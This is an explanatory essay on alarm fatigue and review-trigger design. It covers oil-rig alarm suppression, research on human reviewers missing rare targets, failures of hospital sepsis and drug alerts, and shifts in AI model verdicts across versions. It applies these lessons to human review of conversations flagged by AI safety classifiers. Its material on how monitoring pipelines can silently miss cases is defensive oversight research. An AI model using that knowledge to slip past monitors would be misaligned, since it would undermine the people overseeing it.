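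The formula also shows how a timer can delay or miss a real fault. If a fault puts every reading over the limit, an alarm with a three-in-a-row timer sounds two readings late. If a less obvious fault gives each reading a 50% chance of being over the limit, the alarm takes 14 readings on average to sound, instead of two without the timer. If that fault lasts for only five readings, the alarm has a 25% chance of catching it with the timer and a 97% chance without it.

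*Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) applies a delay timer to the output of a predictive model. The alarm fires only if the predicted probability of a bad outcome stays above a threshold for a set number of events. The method chooses the delay and the threshold together because each affects how well the other works. A replacement model whose scores fluctuate more or less would presumably need new values for both.

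### Silencing an alarm on purpose

An alarm can be useless even when its reading is accurate, as most of the alarms at Pryor Trust were. Smoothing the signal would not have helped there, because the pits really had gained mud.

Shelving lets an operator hide an alarm for a limited time, after which it returns automatically. It suits an alarm from a broken sensor that is awaiting repair. But shelving hides real warnings as well as nuisance ones, so the operator gets no alert if a real problem arises before the time runs out. The time limit matters because people forget what they have hidden. In interviews for the *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), operators of a particle accelerator said they had to remember which alarms they had bypassed. One forgot about a bypass until noticing that something was wrong with the system. The set of alarms that should be bypassed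 changed with each experiment, so operators had no reliable list to check against, and some kept their own.

Repeated shelving is also evidence that an alarm needs attention. Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts* recommends that plants regularly review alarms that operators often shelve or disable.

Suppression by design replaces the operator's decision with a rule that engineers approved in advance. A plant might suppress a pump's low-flow alarm whenever the pump is off, which would have prevented the second false alarm at the Chinese power plant. Nobody has to remember to restore the alarm. But the rule depends on another signal, and if that signal is wrong, as the valve indicator at Milford Haven was, the alarm may stay silent when someone needs it.

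State-based alarming extends this idea to a whole set of alarms and can change their limits as well as turn them off. CSB suggested giving the driller icons for drilling, tripping (pulling or lowering pipe), circulating and surface work, each with its own alarms already configured. This approach can fail when the operation changes. At about 11 pm, the crew at Pryor Trust went from pulling pipe to circulating mud, and the pit readings became informative again. The pit gain alarm would have given a true warning at 12:34 am, but it would have stayed off if the driller had been using state-based alarms and had forgotten to select the new operation.

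The reference values have to change too. Another alarm sounded if the volume in the pits was more than 40 barrels from a benchmark of 449. The pits already held 521 barrels when circulation began, so the alarm would have sounded almost regardless of what the well did. A review threshold left over from an earlier AI model is out of date in the same way.

### When it is safe to suppress an alarm

Crews will always need to silence some alarms. Silencing them was so dangerous at Pryor Trust because nobody else could see that the crew had done it, nobody had to approve it, it had no time limit, and the other ways of detecting gas were not working.

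Pason kept the alarm system's status in internal developer logs, and CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* for the company confirms that customers received no alarm data. Patterson's managers therefore had no routine way to find out how often drillers turned the alarms off. The same gap has occurred with an AI classifier whose flags nobody recorded. By March 2021 Pason had released software that gives customers the alarm settings, an activation log and the on/off status. CSB also told Patterson to track how often its crews turned off the alarms or set them wrongly, which took until December 2024, more than five years after the recommendation. Lyon (2024), in *Board Action Report*, attributes the delay to the pandemic and to Patterson's need to work with outside suppliers.

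Someone also has to be responsible for deciding when alarm settings change. Patterson gave its drillers no guidance on changing them between operations, so each driller decided alone, in the middle of a shift. The company later adopted guidelines from the International Association of Drilling Contractors instead of writing a single alarm philosophy, and CSB accepted this as an alternative, according to its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022). CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) reports that the association has since added guidance on state-based alarms.

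An expiry on a silenced alarm forces someone to decide again whether to silence it. At Pryor Trust, one shift silenced the alarms, and the silence carried over into the next. The new shift briefly turned the alarms back on, but this made no difference because the settings were still wrong. An expiry is useful only if someone corrects the alarm before the silence expires or has a good reason to extend it.

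While an alarm is off, there has to be another way to detect the same danger. The crew at Pryor Trust had two other ways to detect gas. They could compare the volume of mud they pumped in with the volume of pipe they had removed, but the driller struggled with the electronic form for this. They could also stop the pumps and watch whether the well kept flowing. Patterson's policy required 27 of these checks on this well and the one before it, but its crews carried out two. A team that mutes a noisy AI classifier also needs a substitute, such as an audit sample that includes the cases the classifier would have flagged, and needs to confirm that someone is reading it.

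## Experiments on people who answer mostly false alarms

People respond less to true alarms after hearing too many false ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. If the alarms at Pryor Trust had sounded all night, the crew might have ignored them by morning, when nearly all of them would have been true. Shlomo Breznitz popularized the idea in the book *Cry Wolf* (1984). In Breznitz's experiments, volunteers expected an electric shock, learned it was cancelled, and then received a second warning. The second warning frightened them less, which Breznitz interpreted as a loss of credibility.

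Later researchers measured how often people responded to alarms rather than how much they feared them. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of participants answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true. The other 10% tended to answer all of them or none. Matching is a poor strategy when a missed emergency does much more harm than a wasted response. If a quarter of the alarms are true and someone answers a quarter of them at random, they will ignore three quarters of the real emergencies on average.

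In other laboratory experiments, most participants left many alarms unanswered when no more than half were true, but this happened much less when they could check the underlying information, even if checking took effort. A reviewer with a flagged conversation on the screen can always check it, so careless reading is a greater danger than not responding at all.

### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

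An alarm system affects people even when it is quiet. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) distinguishes compliance, the tendency to act when an alert sounds, from reliance, the tendency not to act when no alert sounds. In theory, compliance should depend only on precision, and reliance only on how often nothing is wrong when no alert sounds.

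*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two are independent. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of these imperfect aids made only false alarms and the other made only misses, and the students knew which kind they had.

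| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in 80 trials | none | 40 | 72 | 8 |
| Share of alerts that were true | n/a | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d*′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

*d*′ measures how well someone distinguishes real failures from normal readings, regardless of how cautious they are about reporting failures. Students whose aid made false alarms did worse on this measure than students with no aid. They agreed with 93% of the true alerts and 35% of the false ones. They took about four times as long to agree with true alerts as students with a perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first.

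False alarms damaged reliance too. The aid never missed a failure, so these students had no reason to watch the gauge while it was silent, yet their joystick work suffered even then. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole aid as unreliable. This group also heard 72 alerts, compared with eight in the miss group, which may have mattered. With about eight students in each group, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

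The paper's conclusion that false alarms do more harm than misses should not guide the threshold for a review trigger. The students whose aid missed failures could still see the gauge, and they caught about 95% of those failures. Reviewers can't compensate in this way, because a conversation that the trigger misses never appears in their queue.

They would also have little reason to suspect a problem. In the opening example, the update that lowered sensitivity quadrupled the number of missed cases. But the trigger leaves more than 94,000 sessions unselected both before and after the update, and the share of those correctly left out falls only from 99.99% to 99.96%.

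### How firm is the 70% estimate?

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled experiments that compared people using imperfect aids with people working alone. More reliable aids helped more, and the fitted line crossed zero benefit at about 70% reliability. Below that, people on average did worse with the aid than without it. The line averages over quite different aids, and Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people's dependence on an aid may also change with how obvious its errors are.

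Reliability here is the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly, so it doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. Two aids in the student experiment were 60% reliable, but one gave false alarms and the other missed failures. Only the one with false alarms made people significantly worse at detecting failures than they were with no aid.

The measure is even less informative when real cases are rare. The original trigger in the opening example classifies about 95% of sessions correctly, far above 70%, although fewer than 2% of the cases in its queue are real. A trigger that never fired would classify 99.9% of sessions correctly.

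The comparison with no aid also changes, because a student could watch one gauge without help but nobody can read 100,000 sessions a day. If reviewers picked 5,085 sessions at random, they would come across about five of the 100 people who needed a reviewer, whereas the trigger sends them 90. Even a trigger with very low precision is therefore much better than none, provided that reviewers recognise the real cases. The 70% figure shows that a bad aid can do harm, but it is not a minimum precision for a review queue.

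### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

The strongest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from professionals at work. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft getting too close to each other, and 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not lose safe separation more often.

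One explanation is that controllers did not depend on the alerts. They were already watching the aircraft, and often acted before the alert sounded. A false alert may also seem reasonable to a controller if the two aircraft are close, unlike an alert with no visible cause. And because a missed conflict can kill people, controllers have a much stronger reason to check than students in a laboratory do.

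The difference may also come from the type of study. Wickens and colleagues compared existing facilities, which could have differed in staffing or traffic as well as in false alerts. The alerts at those facilities were also right about half the time. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in similar airspace were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts false. A review queue in which 98% of cases are harmless is closer to that system than to the facilities Wickens and colleagues studied, where controllers kept responding.

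Reviewers also lack the controllers' main advantage, which is having followed the aircraft for some time before the alert. A reviewer usually knows nothing about a user until the flag arrives. Hospital staff, who often override computer alerts, fall between the two in how much they know beforehand.

### Why people miss rare targets

Even a reviewer who opens every case may fail to recognise a real one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images somewhat like those from airport baggage scanners. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence or rare-target effect.

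*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before saying one was present, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and the necessary data were missing for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

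Raising a queue's precision could therefore help reviewers catch more of the real cases in it, as well as save them time. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports miss rates at target frequencies close to the precisions in the opening example. Searchers missed 31% of targets when 2% of images contained one and 19% when 10% did. If reviewers missed real cases at the same rates, they would recognise about 62 of the 90 in the original queue. After an update that cut false positives by 85% and left sensitivity unchanged, they would recognise about 73. If the update also lowered sensitivity to 60%, they would receive only 60 real cases and recognise at most 49, fewer than before the update despite their better recognition rate.

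These numbers are only illustrative, because the searchers were looking for pictures of tools and took less than three seconds on average. Speed seems to have caused many of their mistakes. Fleck and Mitroff gave half of their 20 participants a key to correct their previous answer, and those participants missed 10% of targets whether targets appeared in 10% or 2% of images. They argue that people often noticed the target just after pressing the wrong button. They doubt that the effect explains errors by radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

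A reviewer who spends two minutes on a conversation and can reopen it should make fewer mistakes of this kind. But too many false positives would again put pressure on reviewers to answer quickly.

Slower work does not remove every cause of missed targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people at intervals during 1,420 searches whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect. They varied how rare the targets were but could not assign people to daydream, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a direct test would be. Expertise may not protect people either, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

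Reviewers can also miss a rare category of cases even when overall precision is good. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer whose queue is mostly hacking cases might similarly overlook an occasional case about biological weapons.

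### When rarity makes people stricter

The laboratory task closest to a reviewer's work produced the opposite result. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) asked 84 students to approve or reject 240 short research proposals, as a university ethics board might. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4% for half of the students, those students began to reject ambiguous proposals they would have approved earlier. In a similar experiment with coloured dots, the shift occurred even when the researchers told people to be consistent and paid them for it.

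Feedback may explain why rarity sometimes makes people miss targets and sometimes makes them report too many. If people learn after each answer whether they were right, they discover that "no" is nearly always correct and become reluctant to say "yes". Without feedback, they may take a long run of "no" answers as a sign that they are being too lenient. *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022) describes a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions, in which rarity made people more reluctant to report disease only when they received feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect with feedback after every answer, but their searchers became more reluctant even without it.

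Reviewers of AI conversations seldom find out whether they judged a case correctly. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), a study of security professionals who check identity documents, points out that nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. The ethics-board result may therefore predict how reviewers of AI conversations behave better than the baggage-search results do, though it comes from students reading proposals of no more than 37 words.

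If so, an upstream change could alter reviewers' standards as well as their workload. When Levari and colleagues ran the dot experiment in reverse, increasing the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, people became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. A classifier update that raised precision might likewise lead reviewers to dismiss borderline conversations they would have escalated a month earlier. The team would then confirm fewer cases and might wrongly conclude that users had become safer. Giving reviewers some of the same cases before and after the update, without telling them which, would help reveal such a shift.

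Inserting cases with known answers can also reduce misses. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback to a block of 250 reduced misses on the ordinary displays, whether the researchers scattered the added displays or grouped them in the middle. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. Airports already insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images in a similar way.

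In the opening example, raising the share of real cases from 1.8% to 10% this way would mean adding about 465 test cases a day, which would give reviewers 9% more to read. But test cases copied from last year's misuse might not help reviewers recognise this year's.

### Reviewers who read AI output

No recent AI study has yet matched the alarm experiments by having the same reviewers read the same flagged conversations at different levels of precision. The closest work is on people who check AI-written research. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts scored the results of 280 runs of AI research systems without knowing how each system was set up. Their average agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They sometimes disagreed despite having a written scoring guide and relevant doctorates, so a team reading ambiguous conversations can expect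 some disagreement even when its trigger works well.

At large AI companies, another model may decide which cases people see. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that one company's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach human reviewers. With so few cases, reviewers should have time to read each one carefully. The share of real problems among those cases depends on whatever selects the 50, so a change in that step could alter reviewers' standards even if the original classifier stayed the same. The paper proposes scoring how well human reviewers detect problems, since they may have to catch what the AI monitors miss.

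## Hospital alerts that flooded and alerts that stopped

Hospital software warns doctors and nurses about dangerous drug combinations, overdue tests and patients who may be getting worse. Hospitals often leave the rules behind these alerts unchanged for years, while the patients, drug codes and other software the rules depend on keep changing. In early 2020, one rule produced 43% more alerts across 24 American hospitals, and nurses at the University of Michigan complained within weeks. Another rule, at a Boston hospital, gradually stopped working, and nobody noticed for more than three years.

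### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

In sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection damages the organs. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts at a threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day.

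| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Wong and colleagues say a larger share of patients had alerts because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which kept healthier people out, and because the patients who remained were sicker on average.

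The loss of healthier patients cannot explain the whole change. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced only 953 alerts, or 14% of patients. The other 410 alerts came from patients who were sicker than the hospitals' usual ones, or whom the model scored as sicker. The threshold set a minimum score, with no limit on how many patients could reach it.

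The daily alert count did not reflect the change right away. In the first week after the COVID-19 cases began, the share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise, but the count fell slightly, from 921 a day to 911, because the hospitals were emptying.

Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the extra alerts were false. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the pandemic's first wave went to intensive care or died, so many of the alerts were probably for patients in real danger. But hospitals had designed much of their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections, so an alert could correctly identify a very ill COVID-19 patient and still prompt the wrong treatment.

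Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020. Pausing alerts can harm patients if the alerts are good. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found that patients were 19% less likely to die in emergency departments with a sepsis alert system, although this is an association across many different systems.

### What the Epic alerts were worth

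Michigan may have lost little by stopping its alerts. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the same hospital, all from before the pandemic. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At a threshold of 6, the model alerted on 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, giving it a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. Clinicians had already given antibiotics in time to most of the sepsis patients it caught. Only 183 alerts, or one in 38, were for sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

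Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before anyone evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how a model performs across a population.

Epic had reported that the model had a 76% to 83% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, a common measure of accuracy. Michigan's figure was 63%. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to definitions. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Michigan's researchers used a definition closer to the government's and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. According to Healthcare IT News's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher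 threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but could not catch any of the two thirds of cases the model was already missing.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, while hospitals train the second on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, the new version's precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

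The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases and received fewer alerts. A hospital that installed the new version but kept the old threshold of 6 would have received more alerts than it would have with any of the four systems' settings.

Even the 60% is a high estimate, because the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, when the new version gives no reliable score without a blood count. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, sensitivity there falls to about 42%.

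One response to low precision is to mute repeat alerts. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, muting repeats for eight hours after each alert greatly reduced the number of alerts but left precision low. Muting could also hide real cases, because a false alert soon after admission could suppress a true one within the next eight hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found that 13.6% of scores in the first two hours of a stay reached the alert threshold, compared with less than 3% later.

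More than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version in August 2025, and 95 used the second.

### The thyroid reminder that faded away

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, can damage the thyroid. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston therefore used an automatic reminder for doctors to order a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 someone changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but the reminder still used 40.

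Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, explain why nobody noticed. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients had the new code, but they would not have needed a reminder for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as existing patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started. An AI developer that moved only new accounts to a new model could cause the same slow decline in a review queue.

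Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear during a demonstration of the software. The hospital fixed it the next day. By then the reminder had appeared 23,519 times, about 9,800 fewer than the researchers estimated it should have. The number of patients affected was smaller, because one patient can set off the same reminder many times.

The reminders that still appeared were presumably as accurate as ever, so doctors had no reason to complain. As with the classifier update in the opening example, the loss of the others would have looked like an improvement.

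The discovery led the team to graph all 201 active alerts, and they found three more malfunctions.

| Alert | What went wrong | Alerts compared with the number expected | Duration | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Drug code changed | 9,774 too few | 39 months | A researcher, by chance |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Two conditions added to the rule, apparently by accident | 176,708 too few | 850 days | Researchers, from the graphs |
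| All reminders | Software upgrade | 859,182 too many | A few days | Users, immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | Outside drug-classification service failed | 69,592 too many | 19 days | Users, almost immediately |

The largest flood of alerts was caused by an upgrade that was supposed to have no effect on reminders. One of the resulting reminders recommended a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, an obvious error. Another rule suggested antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for patients who did not appear to be taking one. It relied on an outside service to classify drugs. After a server restarted, the service reported that no drugs were antiplatelets, so the rule also fired for patients who were already taking one. Users complained at once, but the hospital took several weeks to find the cause because the fault was outside the alert system.

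The lead-test rule had gained conditions on sex and smoking status with no values filled in, so no child could meet them. The official change log had no entry for the rule since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to learn what had happened. Similar reminders for children aged one, three and four worked throughout, so comparing alert counts across the four reminders would have exposed the problem quickly.

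Wright and colleagues then surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and about two thirds had them at least once a year. Software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields were the most common causes, each named by 18 respondents. User reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 hospitals, but reviews of alert performance had revealed them at only six. No respondent was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users.

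The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the 93% may not apply to hospitals in general. The survey is also biased towards undercounting malfunctions, because officers could report only those they knew about, and users rarely report an alert that fails to appear. Later work suggests that Boston was not unusual. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports similar patterns across organisations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases involving how software records the way a patient takes a drug, some with false alerts and others with missing ones.

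### How clinicians answer frequent alerts

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, according to a review cited in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025). *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts for drug interactions labeled "very severe", the most serious label. Half of the alerts were for one pair of drug types, both used to prevent blood clots.

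Many overrides are correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the primary care providers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% appropriate. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive care clinicians override about 90% of interaction alerts, and that about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. If both figures describe the same alerts, clinicians wrongly override about 14 of every 100 and accept 10. They would be dismissing more than half of the alerts that deserve a response, even though most of their decisions are right.

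The number of alerts seems to matter more than how long clinicians have been receiving them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians accepted about a fifth of reminders about recommended care and less than 1% of drug alerts. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that a clinician would accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell as the proportion of reminders repeated for the same patient rose. But when the clinic network introduced six new reminders, acceptance did not steadily decline over the following months, which it would have if clinicians had simply got used to them.

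Taken literally, the 30% figure means that extra reminders soon reduce the total number accepted. Two reminders per visit produce 40% more accepted reminders than one (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). A third adds only 5%, and a fourth reduces the total by about 7%. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit. However, the study compared different clinicians, so the reminders may not have caused the whole difference in acceptance.

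*The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that fewer alerts can change behaviour. Nine Dutch intensive care units switched, one after another in random order, to a system that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, the adjusted rate at which staff gave these combinations fell by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so the result combines the effect of removing poor alerts with that of introducing good ones. The researchers chose which alerts to keep by clinical importance, and raising the threshold on an unreliable score would not have selected alerts that way.

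### Monitoring clinical AI after deployment

In 2024, 58% of American hospitals that used machine learning in their record systems evaluated and monitored it after deployment, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025). Detailed accounts of how they do so are scarce, as Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) note in *State of the AI*, a report on 17 algorithms the Mayo Clinic built for its radiologists.

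Alert logs make floods fairly easy to find. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, reviewed six months of alerts at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals. Of about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff, 11 caused nearly half of all overrides. One of the 11, which warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions, surged in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in the rule and no recent change to it. Interviews suggested that the alert surged because the hospitals had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Many nurses also thought checking isolation was the infection-control team's job, so the researchers recommended sending the alert silently to that team.

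A log of alerts is much less helpful when a model begins to miss cases. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019, keeping the threshold at a 10% risk. For every 100 patients, the model produced seven more false positives and missed one more case in the later period. Staff would see all seven false positives but not the missed case, which was one of only 11 patients with sepsis.

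Hospitals eventually learn who had sepsis, but the answer can come late. *Validation is not enough* (2026), which followed clinical AI systems after deployment, gives a typical delay of three to 14 days for a sepsis model. It also found that a model can keep ranking patients well while its scores stop matching the patients' actual risk. For example, if every score dropped by a third, the ranking and any accuracy measure based on it would stay the same, but fewer patients would reach a fixed threshold.

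With some systems, hospitals may never learn whether the AI was right unless someone checks. Radiology departments normally find errors by comparing one reader's report with another's. If AI reports "normal" chest X-rays without a radiologist, that check disappears. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that radiologists read an audit sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal, and warns that waiting for staff to report errors is unlikely to be enough. The sample has to be large if errors are rare. If one in 1,000 of these X-rays is actually abnormal, radiologists who read 300 have a 74% chance of finding no errors.

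## The same inputs under successive model versions: refusals and scores

A hospital can't keep its patients the same while it replaces its software, so it rarely learns how much of a change in alerts came from each. AI researchers can give an old and a new version of a model the same text. If the answers differ more than they would between two runs of the same version, the cause is the model or the software around it.

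Successive versions of a model can give very different results on the same inputs. In an experiment from November 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus released in February accepted 62% of a set of research papers, while the version released in September accepted 10%.

### Twenty models review the same papers

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference had decided on any of them. Each model completed the conference's review form, rated the paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and then estimated the paper's percentile among all submissions. Guo counts a 3 or a 4 as acceptance.

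Guo preregistered the main test. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the acceptance rate fell from 62% under Claude Opus 4.6 to 10% under Opus 5.5. On 60 papers from the same random draw, it fell from 68% under Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% under Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper went from rejected under the older model to accepted under the newer one.

On a smaller set of 24 papers, successive Opus versions accepted 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12%, so nearly all of the fall came from two of the four upgrades. A small change after one upgrade is therefore no reason to expect a small change after the next. OpenAI's models never accepted more than 29%.

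Random variation explains little of this. When Guo reran the two Opus and two Gemini versions on the smaller set, between one and five papers per model crossed the line between a 2 and a 3. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) found similar stability in an unchanged GPT-4o-mini, which matched 97.2% of its earlier decisions when rerun on the same complaints.

Rewording the instructions did not close the gap. The original prompt warned the models that the conference rejects most submissions. Without that warning, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. When Guo then told both versions that about 30% of submissions get in and to rate accordingly, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. A team can't count on controlling the size of a review queue by telling the model how many cases to select.

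Guo considers a rule that flags every paper the AI rates below 3. On the smaller set, it would have flagged 4 of 22 papers under Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 under Opus 5.5. Anyone reviewing the flagged papers would have gone from seeing a few to seeing almost all of them, although neither the papers nor the rule had changed.

### Swapping the critiques

A reviewer first finds faults and then turns them into a rating. To learn which step had changed between versions, Guo removed every score and every mention of acceptance from the models' reviews. Each version then rated its own critiques and the other's, without seeing the papers. The critiques must have changed if one version rates the old and new ones differently, and the scoring must have changed if the two versions rate the same critique differently.

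The third and last part is how much more often a version accepts papers in its full reviews than when it rates its own critiques alone. Opus 4.6 accepted 65% of 79 papers in its full reviews but 28% from its critiques alone, a gap of 37 percentage points. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 14% and 7%, so the gap shrank by 30 points to 7.

| Change in acceptance, in percentage points | Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol |
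|---|---|---|---|
| From different critiques | −35 | −51 | −4 |
| From different scoring of the same critique | +14 | +1 | 0 |
| From less generosity in the full review | −30 | −21 | −21 |
| Total | −51 | −71 | −25 |

Most of the Gemini change came from more damaging critiques. For Opus, the critiques and the lost generosity mattered about equally.

The newer Opus's objections seem to be mostly grounded in the papers. It listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older version, and another model judged that the papers' text supported 83% of the newer version's weaknesses and 87% of the older version's. A new safety classifier might likewise send more cases to human review because it detects more problems.

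The split also depends on whether the scorer has the paper. Opus 5.5 was 17 points more lenient than Opus 4.6 towards the same critiques in the smaller set without the paper, but 14 points harsher with it. Guo points out that this affects a proposal by Chen and colleagues to have an AI score reviewers' written reasons and escalate any review whose own score is far from the AI's. After an upgrade, that trigger could escalate different reviews even if the reviews themselves had not changed.

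### Ranking survives better than level

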